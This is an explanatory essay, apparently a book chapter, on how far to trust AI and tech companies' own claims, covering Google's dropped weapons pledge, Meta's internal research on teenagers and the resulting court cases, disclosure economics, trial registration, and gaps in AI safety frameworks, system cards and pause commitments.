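Google published its principles for AI in June 2018, after a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a programme in which its technology was helping the US military analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees had signed a petition against the work and dozens had resigned. Google then said it would not renew the contract. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, the company also promised not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (Coldewey, 2018) quoted the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as calling the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research".

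In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on difficult questions under these principles, such as the use of facial recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including a philosopher, a privacy researcher and a former diplomat, and set out plans for four meetings that year. Google ended the council nine days after announcing it, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

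The dispute over Google's AI ethics council was about who should be on it. BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported that one member had declined to serve and that Google staff had petitioned against another. MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* identified the first as Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher who didn't think the council was the right forum for such work. The staff objected to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The dispute illustrates McGrath's point that people have no agreed way to recognize good moral judgement.

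Outsiders can learn little about Google's ethics from the council's collapse, since even a company that wanted serious advice could have chosen its advisers badly. Had the council survived, its approval would also have been fairly weak evidence, because Google had chosen the members and could dismiss them all. The evidence is stronger when a company gives something up to follow advice, as OpenAI may have done when it put its "adult mode" on hold after its advisers objected.

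In February 2025 Google replaced its principles and dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance. The announcement, *Responsible AI*, gave reasons for the new principles but did not mention the pledge. It said that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a technology that billions of people use, and that governments and international bodies had published common standards. It also pointed to global competition over AI, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies sharing their values should help support national security.

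The growth of AI is a good reason to review old principles, but it doesn't explain why Google removed this one. Common standards could replace a company's own rule only if they covered the same question. The argument about democracies is more relevant, because a democratic government may be less able to defend its people if the best AI companies refuse to work with it. Someone could accept that argument and still want Google to rule out particular weapons.

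Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check that the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles had paired a similar test with a list of things Google would not do. Dropping the list left more to Google's own judgement, because outsiders can sometimes find out whether a company is building weapons but will find it much harder to check whether it has weighed benefits against risks correctly. Google (2026) later described the new principles as reflecting its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

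### Military work at other AI companies

Other companies had already relaxed their rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, though it still prohibited using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity. In November 2024 Meta, whose terms had barred military uses of its Llama models, made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. It argued that America and its allies would benefit if American models became the global standard. That month Anthropic also began offering its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies through the software company Palantir.

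These changes don't reveal much about the companies' motives. A good argument for defence work could have persuaded all of them at about the same time, but so could the prospect of government contracts.

Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 is better evidence. The US Defense Department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and in response the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI then agreed to provide models for the military's classified networks and said its agreement contained similar limits. Because Anthropic's refusal put valuable business at risk, it is fairly strong evidence that the company meant what it had said about those two uses, but much weaker evidence that it had chosen the right limits. A pacifist would say the company should not work for the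 military at all, while others would say elected governments should make such decisions instead of companies.

### When changing a principle is right

A company that never changed its principles would have to ignore new facts and good arguments. Governments change theirs too. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany dropped a long-standing policy against sending weapons into conflict zones, and many people who had supported the policy thought this was right. An AI company might similarly conclude that a ban it adopted in peacetime would leave people defenceless in a war.

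Outsiders can look for signs that a company changed its mind for good reasons. It should admit that it has changed and identify the fact or argument that persuaded it. It should also act on its reasons when they are inconvenient. For example, if Google's reason is that democracies need its help to defend themselves, it should be ready to refuse profitable work that would help a government threaten democracy. A company can make its principles more credible by stating in advance what would lead it to abandon them, and by consulting people outside the company who would bear the consequences.

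Google explained in 2025 why it had revised its principles, but readers had to compare the old and new versions to discover that the pledge on weapons was gone. An employee who stayed at Google in 2018 because of that pledge relied on a promise that lasted less than seven years and that Google could withdraw without anyone else's consent.

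## How a company's interests change what its own report is worth

A company that reports on the safety of its own product has a conflict of interest, because it usually earns more if the report is reassuring. According to Goldman, the philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people may accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. A large financial stake can be such a reason, but its strength depends on how the stake affects the report. The company may lie or publish only the results that suit it, or its staff may sincerely misread the evidence because they want a particular answer.

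Lying is risky in a large company, because many other people may know the truth and their emails can end up in court.

Selective reporting can weaken a study as evidence even if every number in it is correct. In the earlier example of the safety team, a harmful chatbot had a 30 percent chance of passing the company's only study, and a pass raised a reader's confidence from 50 to 77 percent. Now suppose the company is willing to run five separate studies and publish only a pass. A harmful chatbot passes at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. The likelihood ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.2, and a published pass raises the reader's confidence only from 50 to 55 percent.

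Sincere bias is the hardest distortion to detect, because the people who have it aren't hiding anything. A parent who met the company's researchers and found them honest would have ruled out lying and perhaps selective reporting, but not sincere bias.

### How taking a side changes a person's judgement

The psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people to imagine that one worker had done seven hours of a job for $25 and another had done ten. On average, people who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker thought $35.24 was fair pay for the ten hours, while those who imagined themselves as the seven-hour worker thought $30.29 was fair.

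*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that tested judgements of fact as well as fairness. In the main experiments, pairs of people read the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000, with one person playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before they negotiated a settlement, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a small bonus, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Yet when people knew their side before they read the file, those playing the motorcyclist guessed $18,555 higher, on average, than those playing the driver.

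Other pairs read the file and made their guesses before they learned which side they would take. The gap between their guesses was $6,936, small enough to be due to chance. Only 6 percent of these pairs then failed to settle, compared with 28 percent of the pairs who had known their side from the start. Failing to settle cost both players money, so the bias left them worse off. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias arises because people with a side to defend give more weight to the arguments that favour it when they evaluate information.

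Warning people about the bias didn't help, because they expected it in their opponent and not in themselves. But asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of failed negotiations from 35 to 4 percent.

Experienced negotiators show the same bias. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Babcock and Loewenstein asked school board presidents and teachers' union leaders in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own. Negotiators use such comparisons to argue about pay. The districts that union leaders named paid teachers about $700 a year more, on average, than those that board presidents named. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that the more biased the two sides in a laboratory bargaining game were about what was fair, the longer their costly strikes lasted.

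A company's analysts studying its chatbot know which side they are on before they see any data. They may do better than the people in the lawsuit experiment, who had only a small bonus at stake and no professional reputation to protect. They may also do worse, since they have been on the company's side for years instead of an hour and may own shares in it.

### Who paid for the study

Medical researchers have measured how studies' conclusions vary with funding. In 1999 Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared 44 published articles on the costs of six cancer drugs. One of the 20 articles sponsored by drug companies (5 percent) reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with nine of the 24 sponsored by nonprofits (38 percent).

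To see how bad this could be, suppose both groups studied equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were always right. Then 38 of every 100 company studies should have been unfavourable, but only five were, so at least 33 of those 38 (87 percent) came out as neutral or favourable. A neutral or favourable conclusion from a company would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.87, or 1.15, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

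But sponsors may be choosing to fund studies of drugs that are better value. A drug company can do a rough calculation first and decide not to pay for a full study of a drug that looks like poor value. If only 5 percent of the sponsored comparisons deserved an unfavourable conclusion, the company studies could all have been accurate. We can't tell from the 44 articles which explanation is right. In a follow-up on the same six drugs, Knox and colleagues, from the same research group as Friedberg, found that company and nonprofit studies appeared in similar types of journal but differed in their reporting, particularly in how widely their data applied. They thought this difference might explain part of the gap.

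A much larger body of evidence suggests a smaller effect. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers on industry sponsorship. Company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results for effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. They did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A careful reader might therefore find nothing wrong with a sponsored study, even though the sponsor may have compared its product with a weak rival treatment or left a disappointing study unpublished. This is one reason for registering trials in advance.

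Trials that compare two companies' drugs directly are a good test of the claim that sponsors fund better candidates. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs. In 90 percent of the company-funded ones, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug, so which of the same two drugs came out ahead could depend on who paid for the trial. Sponsors may well choose promising candidates when they test a drug against a placebo, but that can't explain these results, because two drugs can't each be better than the other.

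### Reassurance and admission in the running example

The imaginary chatbot company publishes its own report, concluding that the chatbot does not materially raise the risk of self-harm among teenagers. Suppose the company would reach this conclusion 95 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 80, or 1.19, so a reader who thought the conclusion was 50 percent likely to be true would now think it 54 percent likely. The reader doesn't need to know how much of the 80 percent comes from lying, selective reporting or sincere bias, because all three make the report less informative in the same way.

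Suppose instead that the company admits its chatbot does raise the risk. It would admit this 20 percent of the time if the chatbot were harmful, and 5 percent of the time if it were harmless, because its researchers sometimes raise a false alarm. The admission is four times as likely if the chatbot is harmful, so the reader's confidence that it is harmless falls from 50 to 20 percent.

An admission thus moves the reader's estimate by 30 percentage points and a reassurance moves it by four. This difference follows from how rarely companies admit harm, not from a prejudice against them. On these figures, a reader at 50 percent should expect a reassuring report seven times out of eight, so they learn little from getting one.

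American courts reason similarly. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but they can make an exception when an unavailable witness said something so damaging to his own interests that a reasonable person would have said it only if he believed it. Such a witness can still be mistaken, and so can a company, which is why the reader in the example stops at 20 percent rather than zero.

### When a warning serves the company

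A warning deserves this extra weight only if it works against the company's interests, and many warnings don't. Nearly every company's lawyers will recommend a notice that chatbots can make mistakes and may not suit vulnerable people. If the imaginary company would print the notice 90 percent of the time whether or not its product was harmful, the ratio is 1, and the notice's main effect may be to help the company in court.

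Some warnings also work as advertising. An AI company that calls its next model dangerously capable is also telling investors that it is very capable. Other warnings can hurt competitors. Suppose the imaginary company warns that chatbots harm children and asks for a law requiring age checks, which it already has and smaller rivals can't afford. The warning may be sincere and the law may be a good one, but the company had a reason to speak either way. Admitting a minor fault can also make a company look candid and its larger claims more credible.

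An admission is more convincing if it concerns the company's own current product, contains details that outsiders can check, and leads the company to give up revenue. Private statements by staff can be even more convincing, because the staff aren't trying to impress the public. But staff have interests too. A researcher whose job is to find problems may get a larger budget by finding serious ones.

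### What Meta knew about young users and what it said

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned almost all its 2024 revenue from advertising, so it needs people to keep using its apps. Several lawsuits have made public what its staff wrote about the apps' effects on teenagers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out some of the evidence from one of them. The judge found enough evidence for a trial but did not decide whether the states suing Meta were right.

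In 2018 Meta told the BBC that "at no stage does wanting something to be addictive factor into" its design process. Witnesses in a New Mexico case later described an internal report from the same year that called autoplay, endless scrolling and trivial notifications "addictive-like". The two statements could both be true, because a company can know that some features are addictive without wanting them to be. But most people who heard the denial would have taken it as reassurance that the product wasn't addictive.

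The internal evidence grew over the next two years. Staff wrote in a 2019 presentation on teenage well-being that "addiction is common on IG" and that older teenage girls were the most likely to experience it. That year, colleagues emailed research on problematic use to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. A May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals" drew on nearly 80 of the company's studies. It described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens" and included a diagram that linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent on the app.

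In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit mental health when people used them to connect with others. That September the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook. In one slide, researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Zuckerberg's statement could be true and still leave Congress with a poor idea of what his researchers had found.

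The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems surveyed, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Both points were fair. The survey also relied on teenagers' own opinions about what had affected them, which can't establish cause, and Haugen had chosen which documents to copy. But the company could have published the research itself, with the same explanations, before anyone leaked it.

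Meta's executives kept denying that its apps were addictive. Antigone Davis, its head of safety, told Congress in 2021, "I disagree with calling our products addictive." Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said he didn't believe the research suggested that they were. Meta had a commercial reason to deny this whether or not it was true, so the denials were weak evidence. Its researchers had no such reason to write that addiction was common.

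A November 2025 court filing by school districts and other plaintiffs described a 2020 Meta experiment, Project Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs accused Meta of burying the result. Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed, and people who know they have given up an app may indeed report feeling better because they expect to. That explanation would be easier to believe if the company had also shelved flattering studies with similar flaws.

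### What the courts decided

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). They counted 75,000 violations of a state consumer law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total.

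A day later, a Los Angeles jury decided that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), by the plaintiff's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes the judge as writing that Meta "never provided adequate warnings" to minors about the harms of Instagram's design.

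A New Mexico judge then ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public. His August decision, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, mostly for treatment. He found that Meta had designed features to increase use in ways that harmed teenagers and had not adequately disclosed the risks.

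Meta published regular reports on how often content broke its rules. The judge found them insufficient, partly because they were hard to find. An expert witness also testified that they measured the problems Meta could detect, not the ones users experienced. A report like this can be accurate and still mislead parents about suicide content or sexual exploitation, because the company chose what to count.

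The other internal figures in the ruling are more specific than anything in Meta's public statements. In a 2019 test, teenagers made up 26 percent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for sexual purposes. According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3 percent of teenage weekly users showed signs of problematic use. That presentation came after the 2021 hearings, so it is not evidence of what Davis and Mosseri knew then.

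Meta has maintained that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and it is appealing the Los Angeles verdict. It said it would also appeal the New Mexico ruling and had been open about how hard some of these problems are, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026). In the federal case, its lawyers argued that its denials of addiction could not be false, because the two main manuals of mental disorders don't list social media addiction. The judge answered that a jury could reasonably take Meta's executives to have denied that the apps' design led teenagers to use them compulsively and to their detriment, since the executives had not been talking about a diagnosis.

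Meta's defence is stronger on what caused the harm. Its experts testified in New Mexico that scientific studies do not definitively show that social media damages mental health. The judge preferred the state's experts, one of whom estimated that 1 in 10 New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. But that estimate relied on a survey from a single year, which makes it hard to rule out that unhappiness leads teenagers to use social media more. The estimate also covered all platforms, not just Meta's. The judge accepted that other companies share the blame, that American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more often, and that Meta's apps have benefits. Scientists may go on disagreeing about how much harm Instagram does, but the documents are much better evidence that Meta's public statements left out what its staff had found.

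The federal trial began on August 18, 2026. Cutler (2026) reported in *Meta Platforms to pay up to USD18 billion* that, a week later, Mosseri admitted on the stand that he had promoted new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing that few had adopted them in early tests. This is a very simple form of selective reporting. The tools existed, but he left out the fact parents most needed in order to judge them.

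Meta settled with the states the next day, before Zuckerberg could testify. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) calculates from the agreement that the company will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion, nearly all of it over ten years. Meta denied liability, and the agreement says it is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies sometimes settle claims they think they could defeat, so the settlement is weaker evidence than the documents or Mosseri's testimony.

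Meta's (2026) announcement presented the new limits on teenagers' use as part of its "longstanding efforts" and did not mention what the states had accused it of. Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, warning that teenagers who can't use one app move to another. That is probably true, but Meta would also lose fewer teenagers to its rivals if they had the same limits. On the other hand, Meta must pay the states about $5 billion of the total only if its rivals accept similar terms. Because Meta has reasons both to want and not to want its rivals to follow, its appeal is little evidence of whether it has become more concerned for teenagers.

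### What makes a company's reassurance worth more

In the running example, the company's report is weak evidence because the company would call a harmful chatbot safe 80 percent of the time. If that figure fell to 40 percent, the likelihood ratio would double to about 2.4, and the same report would raise a reader's confidence in the chatbot's safety from 50 to 70 percent.

Legal liability can deter false reassurances if the penalties are large enough. Suppose a false reassurance earns a company $100 million and has a one in ten chance of being discovered. The penalty has to exceed $1 billion before the company should expect to lose money. Meta's maximum payment under its settlement is less than one month of its advertising revenue at the rate it reported for the second quarter of 2026. The settlement also forbids further misleading statements about Meta's safety features, according to *Attorney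 General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Another misleading statement could therefore cost the company more.

Liability can also discourage companies from studying the harm their products do. Much of the evidence against Meta came from its own researchers, and another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to do the research. That company could then truthfully say that it knew of no harm. To prevent this, the law would have to penalize companies for failing to look as well as for hiding what they find.

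The threat of a penalty does little to reduce sincere bias, because managers who believe their own reassurances don't expect to be penalized for them. The lawsuit experiments suggest other remedies. A company could have people grade the chatbot's conversations without knowing which version the company hopes to release, and it could require every safety report to include the strongest evidence against its conclusion.

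Long horizons make a company's report more trustworthy when the people who approve it will still be answerable once the truth comes out. A manager who can sell her shares in two years gains from a reassuring report even if the harm becomes obvious in five. If she can't sell for ten years, she has a reason to find out about the harm now. A company that expects to deal with the same regulator for decades has a similar reason, but it is weaker for a company that thinks the next six months will decide whether it survives.

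Staff who can refuse to approve a report make it more informative, even if the managers above them don't change. Suppose the imaginary company can't publish its reassurance without the signature of its head of safety, who refuses 5 percent of the time when the statement is true and 50 percent of the time when it is false. The company then publishes the reassurance about 90 percent of the time when it is true and 40 percent when it is false. The ratio between these rates rises from 1.19 to about 2.3. A reader who was 50 percent confident that the statement was true becomes 69 percent confident after seeing the signed report, instead of 54 percent. If the company can replace the head of safety with someone more willing to sign after her first refusal, her signature adds much less evidence.

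## What disclosure lets outsiders check

A company's report is more believable if its head of safety can refuse to sign it, but parents still see only the report's conclusion. If the company also publishes its tests and results, parents or someone they trust can judge the evidence. According to a well-known economic argument, companies will publish this even if no law requires it, because buyers will assume the worst about those that don't.

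### Why silence should give a company away

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made this argument in the same year as the economist Sanford Grossman, who was writing about warranties. In an invented example, five companies have each tested how often their chatbot responds well to a teenager in crisis, and their results are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent. A company may keep its result secret but can't lie about it. Parents know that all five have results, and they assume that any silent company has the average result of the silent ones.

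| Results still secret | What parents assume about a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | The companies with 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | The company with 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | The company with 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Companies publish one after another in a process economists call *unravelling*. Each time the better companies publish their results, the average of the rest falls, and another company finds that silence makes it look worse than it is. In the end only the worst company stays silent, and parents can work out its result anyway.

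The argument depends on parents drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information and another had to respond. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other player to react to silence, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many of the other players trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Parents rarely get such feedback about a chatbot, because they seldom find out what a company withheld.

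The unravelling stops if parents trust silent companies a little too much. Suppose they rate a silent company halfway between the average of all five companies and the true average of the silent ones. The companies with 90, 70 and 50 still publish. The other two, with 30 and 10, average 20, but parents assume 35. The company with 30 now looks better by staying silent, so it doesn't publish, and parents believe the worst company handles more than three times as many crises well as it really does.

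Companies also have innocent reasons for silence. Some have never run the test, and others may not know what their audience wants to hear. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) analyses the second problem. If a company published how often its chatbot alerts parents, a high figure might please parents but drive away teenagers, so a cautious company could prefer to publish nothing. Bond and Zeng also cite a study in which restaurants with fairly high hygiene ratings displayed them to stand out from worse ones, but restaurants with the very highest ratings did not.

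A reader should infer less from silence when these other reasons are common. Suppose a company that has studied its chatbot's effect on self-harm would publish a good result 90 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent of the time. Silence is then seven times as likely after a bad result, and a reader who thought good and bad results equally likely should lower the probability of a good one from 50 percent to about 13 percent. But if half of all companies never publish such studies and the other half publish at those rates, silence follows 55 percent of good results and 85 percent of bad ones, and the reader should lower the probability only to about 39 percent.

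A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company discloses nothing. A regulator could do this cheaply by listing which companies have published a given test and which have not. A law requiring every company to publish the test would go further, because a company that didn't publish it would then have no innocent explanation.

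### When admitting a conflict of interest backfires

Companies and researchers often disclose who paid for a study, expecting readers to allow for bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. Their participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely, and some of the advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. People who knew about this incentive didn't discount the advice enough, and advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose it. The advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned their listeners, and they had a reason to exaggerate more if they expected listeners to discount what they said.

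Suppose an adviser privately thinks a chatbot deserves 50 out of 100 for safety. With a hidden stake in the company, he says 60, and his listener believes him. If he has to disclose the stake, he says 75, and the listener subtracts 10 and settles on 65. The listener now knows about the stake, but ends up 15 points above the adviser's real opinion instead of 10.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire, and Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied when and why in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that many of these encouraging experiments are unrealistic, because they make it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Company researchers who have convinced themselves of a reassuring conclusion don't look or feel like liars,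 so a reader who sees "the company funded this study" may not know how far to discount its findings. The notice doesn't make the study less biased, but it does help experts decide which studies to repeat.

### Naming the test before seeing the result

Medicine has a stronger form of disclosure, in which researchers announce what they will measure before they have results. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and much else. If the drug does nothing, each measure has about a 2.5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. With 20 independent measures, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will, and researchers who didn't announce their measures in advance can present that one as the main result.

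Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at what happened when researchers lost this freedom. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers published 30 of them before 2000 without registering any in advance, and 17 of those (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. For the other 25, published in 2000 or later, researchers had first named the main outcome on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register created under a 1997 law. Only two of these (8 percent) found a benefit.

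Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. The later trials didn't face harder comparisons, since 64 percent of them used a placebo, against 60 percent of the earlier ones. Drug companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made the results more favourable, if anything. The treatments weren't untested either, because regulators had already approved them. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the Institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the fall.

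Their best evidence that it mattered comes from the later trials alone. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the one their researchers had named. If the researchers had been free to choose the measure afterwards, nearly half of these trials could have reported a success, not far from the earlier 57 percent. Changes in drugs or care don't affect this comparison, but it can't show that the researchers would have switched measures.

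The fall might be smaller elsewhere. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33 (28 percent) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Low success rates are therefore common in very large trials, but 8 percent is unusually low, and chance can have a large effect in a sample of 25.

An AI company could register a safety test by publishing the method, the pass mark and the version of the model before running it. In the earlier example, a company that ran five studies and published only a pass gave readers almost no evidence. If it had to register all five and publish every result, five passes in independent studies would be strong evidence that its chatbot was harmless. A harmful chatbot passes each study only 30 percent of the time, so five passes would be more than 400 times as likely from a harmless one.

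### What AI companies' documents let a reader check

A safety framework works somewhat like a registration, since it sets out in advance which test results will lead a company to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored how much 12 such frameworks committed their companies to, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere's lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

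Many of the commitments were too vague to check. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", often without saying who would decide. Every framework scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk the company would accept. If a company promises to prevent "severe" harm without defining "severe", even a reader with complete access to its test results can't tell whether it has kept the promise.

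The criteria build on earlier work by Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's co-authors. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent, almost three times the median, so the companies can't all claim that better commitments are impossible. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a poor document.

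System cards have gaps too. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin helped write the checklist, which came out after the three reports. Of the 23 criteria in the paper's summary, 16 were each fully or partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. For instance, no report gave a sample question from a test or stated what result would have proved its conclusion about the model wrong. Unless a report states such a result, a reader can't tell whether the company would have called the model safe whatever the tests showed.

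One of their examples shows how an accurate number can hide a change in risk. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59 percent on a test of practical virology, the same as an earlier model, o1. It used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later used the version they recommend, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had said which version it used, but not that the easier one might fail to distinguish the two models. An expert could have spotted this, but most readers would have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

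Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest. Their comparison is rough because the scores for one test came from a harder version, but readers can learn much more about the danger from it than from a comparison between Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old, but similar omissions are worth looking for in any system card.

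There was even less public evidence that companies had kept an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments on AI that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83 and Apple at 13.

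Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 scored zero. Those 11 may have had excellent security. They had promised to protect the weights but not to publish how, and describing their defences could help an attacker. Some of them hardly built models at all. A zero shows only that outsiders had no evidence either way, which was as much a fault in the commitments as in the companies.

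### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a broader attempt to make disclosures useful to the public. The Institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and whistleblowing. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and the Institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

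The Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety from one that publishes little. The gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek therefore partly reflects how much each company publishes, although the Index also draws on safety benchmarks and news reports of harm.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, campaigns on AI risk. One of the Index's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. The reviewers chose how to weigh the indicators and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much these two affected the results.

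An organization that wants people to worry about AI has a reason to give every company a low grade. It has less reason to put one company above another, so its ranking is probably better evidence than its grades. But the ranking may still favour companies that talk about danger the way the Institute does. The Institute published the evidence its reviewers used, so a sceptical reader can at least use it to grade a company again.

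### Promises to pause

The Index reports, as one of its main findings, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. This finding doesn't depend on grading, so anyone who kept the old documents can check it by comparing them with the new ones.

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its policy had been the strictest. The company had promised to pause development if a model reached certain abilities before the matching safeguards were ready, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, justified this by saying the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI's framework similarly allows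 it to relax its safeguards if another company has released a dangerous model without them. OpenAI says it would do so only if this didn't raise the overall risk, and that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the other company.

A company that pauses alone may achieve little if a less careful rival would take the lead. But when several companies make their standards depend on one another's, each can cite the others as it lowers its own. An outsider who reads such a conditional pledge can't predict what the company will do without also predicting what its competitors will do.

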